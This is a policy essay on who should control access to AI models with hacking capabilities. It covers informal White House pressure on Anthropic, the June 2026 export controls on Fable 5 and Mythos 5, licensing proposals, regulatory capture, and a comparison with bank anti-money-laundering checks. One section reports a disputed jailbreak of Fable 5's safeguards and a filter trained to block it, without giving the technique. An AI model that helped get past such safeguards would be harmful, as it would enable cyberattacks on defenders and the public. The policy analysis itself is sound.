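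It would also have been suing a government whose goodwill it needed. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argued that officials could get much of what a licensing law would give them by making cooperation a condition of federal business, thezvi reports. One critic replied that losing federal business had not made Anthropic give in. Officials also have other forms of pressure, and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating OpenAI, according to Cato.

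Dependence on the government doesn't always stop a company from suing it. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation, but that was a formal act that harmed the company immediately. Anthropic had less to gain by suing over an objection that it could hope to persuade officials to drop.

Organizations that are refused access face a different obstacle, which is linking the refusal to government pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court threw out their case without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely to cause them further harm.

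A hospital that Anthropic turns away would also struggle, because the company might have refused it even without pressure from officials. The 70 organizations in the April plan could make a better argument, since Anthropic wanted to admit them until the White House objected. But they would have had to go to court before Anthropic admitted them, because after that a court could no longer order officials to stop blocking them.

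Cato slightly overstates the problem when it argues that a company can't challenge the government in court if officials publish no reasons. The NRA's case went forward on allegations about private meetings, though the NRA at least knew which official to accuse. On remand in 2025, an appeals court held that the official, Vullo, was immune from damages, so even a plaintiff with a good claim may get no money for past pressure.

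### Whether access to a model is speech

All three cases concerned speech, and courts haven't settled whether they apply to a model that finds software flaws. Coleman argues that developers and users keep their First Amendment rights, including the right to share and receive information. Some courts have held that computer code can be speech, including a federal appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software. But in May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

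Even if a model's answers are speech, the government could argue that it objects to what an exploit does, not to any opinion it expresses. In *Vullo*, the NRA alleged that the state was punishing its views, whereas officials who opposed wider access to Mythos talked about misuse and computing power. A court might treat their request more like a restriction on a tool than a restriction on ideas.

The speech argument would be much stronger if officials used the same power against a company because of its politics. Cato fears that a president could call a model dangerous when the real complaint was that it was "too woke". Without published criteria, a court would find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or politics.

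A statute would give courts a text to examine, but it wouldn't remove these doubts. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks of restricting AI models, warns that a law requiring approval before release could face challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It still considers effective regulation possible if legislators draft it carefully.

If the speech cases don't apply, a company could argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers. But officials can reply that they used no power and only made a request.

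### Who made the decision?

Suppose a hospital expects to get access to a new model, and then the developer tells it to wait. When the hospital asks why, the developer says it is coordinating with the government, and the White House says companies make their own release decisions. Both answers may be partly true, but the hospital has nobody to appeal to.

Informal pressure also makes it hard for voters to tell who is responsible. If officials ask a developer to leave a hospital off its access list and an attacker later breaks into that hospital, the officials can point out that the developer ran the program, and the developer can point to the officials' request. A company could also cite official pressure to excuse a refusal it wanted to make for commercial reasons, and outsiders couldn't check.

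When a company decides alone who gets access, the public at least knows who is responsible, as it would if a public licensing body decided. Informal pressure can obscure who is responsible and let officials influence access without accepting the duties that usually come with public power, such as giving reasons and treating like cases alike.

It is hard for outsiders to check even whether officials treat companies consistently. While the White House was opposing wider access to Mythos, OpenAI was giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to its own list of defenders. *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*, an article by the software vendor MindStudio, notes that Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts at the UK institute's simulation of a corporate network attack, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten. The concern about computing power could explain the different treatment, since it was specific to Anthropic,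 but an outsider can't tell how much it influenced officials.

### The case for informal pressure

The best argument for informal pressure is speed. A developer may discover a dangerous capability weeks before it plans to release a model, while Congress can take years to pass a law. An official who learns that a foreign hacking group is targeting a developer's customers should be able to call the company the same day.

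Informal requests can also protect secrets. The NSA may know why an applicant is dangerous but be unable to explain it without revealing a source. If officials could act only through public orders, they might have to choose between exposing the source and letting the applicant have access.

Defenders can add that officials have no statute to use, so those who saw a serious danger in April could only ask Anthropic to wait or do nothing. Transformer accepts that government involvement isn't necessarily bad, because private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy capabilities that affect national security. Officials also answer to an elected president, which gives them more of a public mandate than Anthropic's security staff have.

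That mandate is weaker than it looks, because the philosopher Chiara Cordelli's argument for public officials depended on the law authorizing them, and nobody had authorized these officials to pick a developer's customers. The three arguments also don't justify everything officials have done. The need for speed can excuse an unexplained request in the first days, but by mid-October the administration had been influencing access for more than five months and still hadn't published its framework. The need for secrecy can excuse withholding the evidence against a particular applicant, but officials could still disclose which office made the decision, what kinds of organization qualify, and how a refused hospital can request a review.

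The lack of a statute gives officials a reason to ask a company to restrict access, but not to threaten it if it refuses. To keep requests distinct from threats, officials can put each request in writing, name the office responsible, set an expiry date, and state that the company may refuse without penalty. The request could stay secret at first, as long as officials sent it to a congressional committee and published it once the danger had passed.

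## Should a public body issue the licenses?

A written request shows which official made it, but it doesn't give that official the right to decide who uses a model. A statute could grant that right. If Congress created a licensing agency, the agency's power to refuse a hospital a license would come from a law that elected representatives had debated and could repeal.

The law could also set the criteria before anyone knew who would apply, which would make it harder to write them to favor or exclude a particular applicant. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how US federal agencies make decisions, normally requires an agency to tell refused applicants its grounds, at least briefly. It also lets them ask a court whether the refusal was arbitrary or went beyond the agency's powers.

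A statute could also forbid every developer in the country to give a listed capability to an unlicensed user, a ban that private vetting lacks. Attackers could then no longer look for the most lenient company. Wrongly refused applicants would also be unable to try another company, so they would depend much more on an appeal.

The United States already licenses access to dangerous materials in biology, one of the fields where AI developers now vet users. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory that wants to keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run. The government publishes the list, and the FBI checks everyone who will handle the listed pathogens and toxins for anything Congress has made disqualifying, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts up to three years, and applicants can appeal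 a refusal.

That program has fewer than 300 registered organizations, whereas OpenAI was opening its cyber program to thousands of individuals in April 2026. A pathogen is also easier to list than an ability such as "exploit development", which ranges from harmless demonstrations to working attack code.

### Licensing models and licensing users

Medicine separates two decisions that people often treat as one when they argue about AI licensing. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a drug, and a doctor decides which patients get it. To prescribe opioids, the doctor also needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration.

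Most proposals for AI resemble drug approval, since they would let the developer choose its users. A public body might let Anthropic release Mythos on condition that Anthropic vetted its users. A researcher Anthropic refused would be no better off than she is now unless the license also set rules for vetting and let her appeal.

Licensing users would also take much more work than licensing models. A few developers each release a few advanced models a year, so licensing models might require dozens of decisions, while licensing users could require tens of thousands.

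### Existing powers in the United States and Europe

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the main American policy on testing advanced models, on June 2, 2026. He had called off an earlier signing, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the final version was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

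The order reaches individual users only if they get a model early and the developer agrees to take part. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. A hospital that got no help couldn't sue under the order, which creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that developers could decline to participate and that 30 days might be too short to find some risks. But declining may be difficult. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure.

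The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied for a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

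These powers apply to the provider and its model. The Commission could perhaps make a developer limit a model to vetted customers, but the Act gives it no role in deciding whether a particular hospital qualifies. Companies that build products on a model can complain that its provider has broken the Act, but refusing access isn't in itself a breach.

| Power | Does it bind developers? | What it can do to a model | Does it reach individual users? |
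|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Test it before release, if the developer agrees | Only in choosing early partners |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall it | No |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Yes | Require a license to provide it | Yes |

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the restricted Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, including at Anthropic. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone.

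Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

#### Authority

Commerce could cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code provides for a public comment period when officials identify emerging technologies to control. It also lets them impose interim controls by telling a person that she needs a license. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

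The statute probably doesn't cover using a model over the internet. Export law treats "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to her home country. But a person who types a question to Fable sees the answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release.

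Commerce could reply that users can copy much of what a model does by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unpersuasive, because the rules don't treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use is an export. He notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. Even on the most generous reading, Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports in 2018 without considering whether the department should decide who uses an AI model.

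#### Reasons

The letter mentioned the danger that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but didn't explain what those agencies could do with them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the concern, and said it understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards.

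The public then heard two incompatible accounts. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, said a jailbreak was serious enough to produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and found a few minor flaws, all of which other public models could find. The jailbreak reportedly came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers.

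An official could have tested much of this dispute by giving the same code to Fable and to a rival's model and comparing the flaws they found. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic ran such tests and that less capable models reproduced the results. Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment, but the letter contained no findings that Anthropic could answer. In a published decision, officials would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than models that could do the same thing.

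#### Review

This letter required a license for nearly the whole world's use of two models, but it got less scrutiny than an ordinary application for an export license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, while Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval.

Courts have less power over export controls than over most areas of government. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on public comment, hearings and judicial review. An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under it as "final and unreviewable". People can still argue in court that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but they can't make the usual claim that a decision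 was unreasonable.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the order on June 23. It employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, and it described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company argued the order went beyond the export statute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so customers regained access to the models through the government's negotiations with Anthropic rather than a court judgment.

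#### Lifting the controls

When Commerce first exempted the list of trusted partners that Reddie described, it was licensing users in the full sense, though without published criteria.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a filter that it said blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In his letter, he reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for reimposing the requirement, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

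The episode makes state control look bad, but supporters of public licensing can fairly reply that they want almost the opposite procedure. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard way to evaluate models. An agency with a wider choice of remedies could have given Anthropic a week to fix the jailbreak, or suspended only the feature that let users scan code.

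However, a licensing statute may lack the safeguards that make public licensing attractive. Congress deliberately left most of them out of the export law, and it might do the same if it created an AI licensing agency and described it as a national security body.

### Proposals in late 2026

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive proposed compulsory testing and auditing of advanced models, with a power to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared these models to airplanes, which need government certification before they can carry passengers. As Rozenshtein notes, he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its reply to the June order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

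On November 30 Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the whole field. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that officials would be able to block models that independent tests found unsafe. It also said developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

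None of the five principles is about choosing customers, though testing could affect which abilities a developer restricts. thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and insisting that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Courts could then hear a claim over a wrongful approval even if a regulator had accepted the developer's safeguards.

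Other proposals differ mainly in how much government power they would create. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says an industry draft from October would override some state laws and let officials block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. The bipartisan Senate proposal falls between these two. It would block unsafe models but allow court challenges to those decisions.

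### Regulatory capture

Axios' *Scoop* reported that Sacks had kept a licensing system out of the June executive order to prevent what he considered "regulatory capture" by the biggest AI companies. Capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

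Licensing could favor large developers through its costs. If an application to release a model cost $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a startup might not be able to. Large developers could also lend the agency their experts, who would naturally think their own company's methods were the right ones.

The agency wouldn't have to apply the same rules to everyone, though. Congress could exempt models below a certain level of hacking ability and have the agency pay for the tests. Licensing users instead of models would also burden small developers less, because they could rely on the agency's checks instead of building their own vetting systems. But customers such as banks and cloud companies would then lobby for criteria that they already met.

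Even without licensing, the companies have taken part in policymaking. Executives reportedly helped narrow the executive order, and participating developers help choose the trusted partners. Bullock argues that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, and that it didn't contain the measures Amodei's essay recommends. If he is right, the company has used its influence to weaken regulation, which is a different problem from the one Sacks describes.

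Capture can also make a regulator lenient instead of exclusive. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". thezvi doubts that required tests and audits would be very effective, and thinks a determined developer could write a risk report that satisfied the rules but revealed little. This objection is more serious for approving models than for approving users, because an official who doesn't know how a new model will behave can still find out whether a penetration-testing firm exists and who its clients are.

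### Unchecked executive power

The libertarian objection is that a president could abuse the licensing system. The Cato Institute already considers the president's power over AI companies largely unchecked. A licensing agency would also give him a permanent staff and a list of every organization that wanted advanced AI. He might use them to reward allies, or to punish a company whose chatbot he disliked.

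The June order makes this worry plausible. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic in their dispute over military use of its models. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that politics caused the order. Amazon's report was a real reason to investigate, and a government determined to punish Anthropic would probably not have restored its models within three weeks.

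A licensing statute would address part of Cato's complaint, which is largely about the lack of rules. It could list the grounds for refusal, forbid officials from considering an applicant's political views, and require written decisions that a judge could compare. If the agency refused a newspaper's security team and approved a similar team at a bank, it would have to explain the difference.

A libertarian can reply that judges often defer to the government on national security, and that vague grounds would let a hostile official find a lawful excuse. An agency led by commissioners with fixed terms might resist a president better, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. Narrow criteria written by Congress may therefore be a safer protection than independent officials.

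R Street, a free-market think tank, objects to the June order on the practical ground that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by their serial numbers. But a model on a developer's own servers has a chokepoint too, because the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did worldwide within hours. The June order's problem was that it couldn't separate dangerous users from harmless ones. R Street's objection is stronger for open-weight models, which no American agency can recall from computers abroad.

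### Delay and secrecy

A public agency could also be too slow. Suppose 10,000 organizations apply when a new system opens, and 40 reviewers each decide five applications a week. The agency would take 50 weeks to finish, and the average applicant would wait about half a year. If other companies matched Mythos as soon as Anthropic expected, some defenders would get their licenses after attackers had comparable tools.

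Congress could shorten the wait by allowing the agency to license whole classes of applicants. For example, the agency might admit every public water utility that met a security standard, which would free reviewers to examine independent researchers and new companies. Congress could also let a developer grant temporary access if the agency missed a deadline. Both measures would admit some applicants whom a full review would have rejected, so they suit moderately dangerous capabilities better than the most dangerous ones.

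Secrecy is harder to fix, because some evidence would help attackers if the agency published it. The NSA's tests under the June order are classified for that reason. But the order itself also stayed secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, and other developers couldn't learn from it how to avoid the same treatment.

An agency can publish its rules even when it has to keep evidence secret. In some immigration and terrorism cases, Britain uses "special advocates", security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it is withheld from. An applicant who is refused a license could have such a lawyer, and the agency could publish a summary of its decision. But the advocate usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the applicant, so if the agency has confused her with someone else, she may never get the chance to point that out.

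### People affected without a vote

The June order also affected people who had no say over the American government. It cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing the models, The Next Web reported. CEPA described anger in Europe and said the shutdown hurt people who were using the models for defense. Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, since it may have reflected a genuine security concern. But whatever the motive, a foreign user such as a German hospital needs to know whether it can influence or appeal such decisions.

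The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if people deserve a vote because a decision could affect their interests, then almost everyone in the world deserves a vote on almost everything. He recognized that this was impractical and suggested alternatives, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

Those alternatives would suit access to AI better than a world election would. An American licensing law could let foreign organizations apply under the same security criteria as American ones, receive reasons for decisions, and appeal. The agency could accept a German authority's existing check of a German hospital. It could also give notice before withdrawing a model that foreign hospitals relied on, except in an emergency. Foreigners would still have no part in writing the law, but they would be less subject to the will of officials they can't vote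 out.

Foreign users have no vote over a private developer's decisions, just as they have none over a national licensor's. But a developer has a commercial reason to keep foreign customers, and those it refuses may be able to use a competitor. A single national licensor would remove that option. These protections help a large German bank much more than a small clinic whose business no developer needs. The EU could create its own licensing body, but it would have little to license if American developers or the American government withheld models from Europe.

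### Whom the public trusts

Public opinion does not settle the matter, because Americans have about as little confidence in the government as in AI companies. In August 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults. About 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

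In spring 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various authorities to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. So an American agency that decided which foreign hospitals could use a model would start with little trust among the people it affected.

Pew's two surveys don't show that Americans' opinion of the government as a regulator of AI improved. In the first, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In the second, a few months later, 44% trusted their own country to regulate it and 47% didn't. But Pew had changed the wording from "confidence" to "trust", which can affect the answers, and the country had changed presidents in between.

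Neither survey asked who should vet users of dangerous capabilities, and both came before Mythos. Many respondents may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or false information. A more useful survey would describe a hospital's application to use a hacking model and ask whether the developer, a public agency or some other body should rule on it. It would also tell people how often each made mistakes, because someone who prefers an agency might change her mind if it refused twice as many hospitals.

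Even a perfect survey would measure only whether people accept a ruler, and acceptance doesn't make a ruler legitimate, as Simmons argued about states. If 80% of people trusted Anthropic to choose users, its decisions would probably meet less resistance, but the other 20% would still be subject to them. An agency acting lawfully under a fair statute keeps its authority even when its approval rating drops. Christiano's equal say belongs to people as voters, who decide on laws and can replace lawmakers, and a poll of a few thousand people gives the public neither power.

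Low trust is still a practical problem for an agency, because vetting depends on applicants telling the truth about their work. A security researcher who expects the government to use her application against her may use an open-weight model instead.

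## What do banks' customer checks show about private firms enforcing public rules?

Instead of creating a licensing agency, Congress could leave vetting to the developers and punish those that do it badly. The standard theory of when this works comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*. He asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that isn't theirs but that they could have disrupted by refusing to cooperate. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which in plainer words are:

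1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, wherever else the wrongdoer might turn.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who face more questions.

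Money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from, easily meets the first two conditions. Drug traffickers already risk decades in prison, and a bank can earn as much from their deposits as from anyone else's. The third condition is harder to meet, because a launderer refused by one bank can try another. American law deals with this by covering nearly every bank, along with casinos, stockbrokers and money-transfer businesses. People still disagree about whether the cost is reasonable.

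Kraakman also described three roles for gatekeepers, as Zittrain explains. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches over a client during a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. AI developers already act as bouncers when they check identity documents and as chaperones when they monitor requests. American banks have to play all three roles.

### One customer's account

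The main American law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has expanded several times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, administers it.

Suppose a woman opens an account for her company, which buys used cars in New Jersey and sells them in West Africa. The business is legal, but it handles cash and receives payments from abroad. The bank first has to identify its customer, so it verifies the company's name, address and tax number. It also asks who owns at least 25% of the company and who runs it, because a criminal could otherwise hide behind a company. Then it asks what the company does and how much money it expects to move, and uses the answers to judge how risky the account is.

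Monitoring starts with the first deposit. The bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 even if nothing looks wrong. Its software also searches for unusual patterns. If the exporter deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row, the software may raise an alert, since criminals often split deposits to avoid these reports. An analyst at the bank then looks for an innocent explanation. *Closing the Gates on Money Laundering*, a 2024 article in the Columbia Business Law Review, cites an estimate that 90–95% of the alerts from traditional rule-based systems are false.

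If the analyst is still suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It generally must file when a transaction of at least $5,000 may involve money laundering, seems designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or has no apparent lawful purpose. This standard is deliberately low. A bank can break the law by failing to report something it merely had reason to suspect, whereas a gatekeeper liable only for crimes it knew about would have a reason not to look too closely.

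The bank is not allowed to tell the exporter about the report. Telling her could prompt a guilty customer to move her money, but the secrecy also prevents an innocent one from explaining her deposits to investigators. The exporter can't sue over the report, because Congress protected banks and their employees from civil liability for filing one.

Filing a report doesn't normally oblige the bank to close the account. But each new alert takes up staff time, and after a year the bank may decide that the exporter isn't worth keeping as a customer and send her a letter saying it has made a business decision. Federal law generally lets people find out why a bank refused them a loan, but it gives her no similar right when a bank closes her checking account.

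### Supervision and the TD Bank case

Government examiners check whether each bank's compliance program works. The program must include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. In *Closing the Gates on Money Laundering*, the possible penalties include fines, restrictions on a bank's business, loss of its charter and imprisonment.

In October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate compliance program. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), executives had kept the bank's budget flat while its profits and risks grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion.

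Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its deposits. Five employees conspired with another network and issued dozens of cards that it used to withdraw cash in Colombia. Fortune (2024) reported that one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." TD also let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close.

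TD's penalties came to about $3.1 billion, and it agreed to let an independent monitor check its compliance for three years. No comparable American law would let officials fine an AI developer for running its access program this badly.

But the penalty came only after federal regulators and TD's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring over the previous decade. The bank left the system almost unchanged until late 2022. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tuch gives two reasons why gatekeepers fail. They depend financially on the clients they monitor, and they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. Both apply to TD, since parts of its program looked adequate on paper.

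The case also shows how rare laundering is. Prosecutors identified about $1 of laundering for every $27,000 that TD left unmonitored. This comparison is rough because the two figures don't cover exactly the same dates and prosecutors probably didn't find everything. Still, it helps explain why honest customers set off most of the alerts.

### Results and costs

Estimates of how well the system works vary with who produced them. In government, FinCEN counts the reports it receives, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the system for Congress, and criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) use the reports. The Bank Policy Institute represents large banks, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells compliance software. The two estimates of intercepted money come from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and from Ronald Pol, an independent researcher.

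| Question | Estimate | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| How many reports do companies file? | 4.6 million on suspicious activity and 20.8 million on cash, fiscal 2023 | FinCEN (government) |
| What does compliance cost? | About 2% of operating expenses at each of three large banks and 5% at one small one, 2018 | GAO (government) |
| | $61 billion a year in the US and Canada, published in 2024 | LexisNexis (industry) |
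| Do investigators use the reports? | 72% of staff surveyed at six federal agencies had used them, 2015–2018 | GAO (government) |
| | More than four in five cases recommended for prosecution involved someone named in a report | IRS (government) |
| | A median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries, 2017 | Bank Policy Institute (industry) |
| How much criminal money do authorities intercept? | Less than 1% worldwide, and probably about 0.2%, 2009 | UN office (intergovernmental) |
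| | About 0.1% or less worldwide, 2020 | Pol (independent) |

The figures on use measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Most IRS cases can involve a report even if most reports never lead to a case. The 4% figure is probably too low. It comes from a few large banks that kept track, and it counts only the times investigators contacted them, though an investigator can read a report without calling the bank. The GAO's 72% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how many reports were useful.

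The estimates of intercepted money also leave out crimes that people never committed because they couldn't safely bank the proceeds, and nobody knows how many crimes were prevented this way. Pol concluded that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover. Even if deterrence is large, that ratio makes it hard to argue that the system comfortably meets Kraakman's fourth condition.

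A small bank also bears a heavier burden for its size, as a small AI developer probably would under a similar law.

### Dropping lawful customers

Some banks respond to the risk of penalties by refusing whole groups of customers instead of judging them one at a time, a practice known as de-risking. Money-transfer shops, charities that work in war zones and banks in small countries are common targets.

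The exporter's account shows why. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns her bank $4,000 a year and costs $2,500 to monitor. She has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a launderer, in which case the bank would lose $5 million in fines and legal costs. That risk adds an expected cost of $2,500, so the bank would lose an average of $1,000 a year by keeping her, and it closes the account even though she is almost certainly honest.

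If the bank had to pay $2,000 whenever it dropped a lawful customer, it would keep the exporter. It would still drop a customer ten times as likely as the exporter to be a launderer, because keeping him would cost $23,500 a year on average. Real banks face heavy penalties for wrongful approvals but hardly any for wrongful refusals, apart from the lost business.

Competition can make checks even stricter. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, imagines two banks that both start with the level of checking that is best for society. If one checks a little more strictly, it pushes launderers toward the other, which responds by doing the same, and both end up checking too much. Huang cites banks that left Caribbean countries rather than stay and profit from a larger share of the market. The poverty that results from losing a bank account also harms people outside the transaction, and neither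 the bank nor the customer considers that harm.

Several sources suggest that the problem is widespread. In 2018 the GAO estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risks in the previous three years. Some of those closures were surely justified. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue, found that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers or extra demands for documents. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of banks handling cross-border payments for other banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, though low profits also contributed to that decline.

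AI developers would probably see some groups of customers as high-risk too. An independent researcher brings in little revenue, takes time to check and could cause an expensive scandal, so a developer facing large fines might stop accepting individuals. OpenAI has already closed its Red tier to individual applicants, even though no law threatens it with such fines.

### The debanking dispute

Conservative groups and cryptocurrency companies have complained that banks dropped them because of their politics or industry, a practice critics call debanking. Some blame regulators and point to Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign begun in 2013 that investigated banks for serving payment companies linked to fraud. Officials said the campaign targeted fraud, but critics said it cut off lawful businesses such as payday lenders.

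In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". He directed bank regulators to stop criticizing banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass a bank. That December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and tobacco, between 2020 and 2023.

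It is unclear how often banks closed accounts for political reasons. When Reuters searched complaints to the federal consumer finance agency in 2025, it found words such as "religion" or "conservative" in only 35 of the 8,361 about account closures. But customers can't complain about a motive the bank hasn't disclosed. Banks are also barred from disclosing suspicious activity reports, so a bank that closes an account after filing one can't fully defend its decision in public.

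In April, FinCEN (2026) then proposed what it called a fundamental reform of the compliance rules, partly to reduce the burden on banks. Banks would give more attention to higher-risk customers and less to others. FinCEN also acknowledged that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve made a similar proposal in July, under which its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures.

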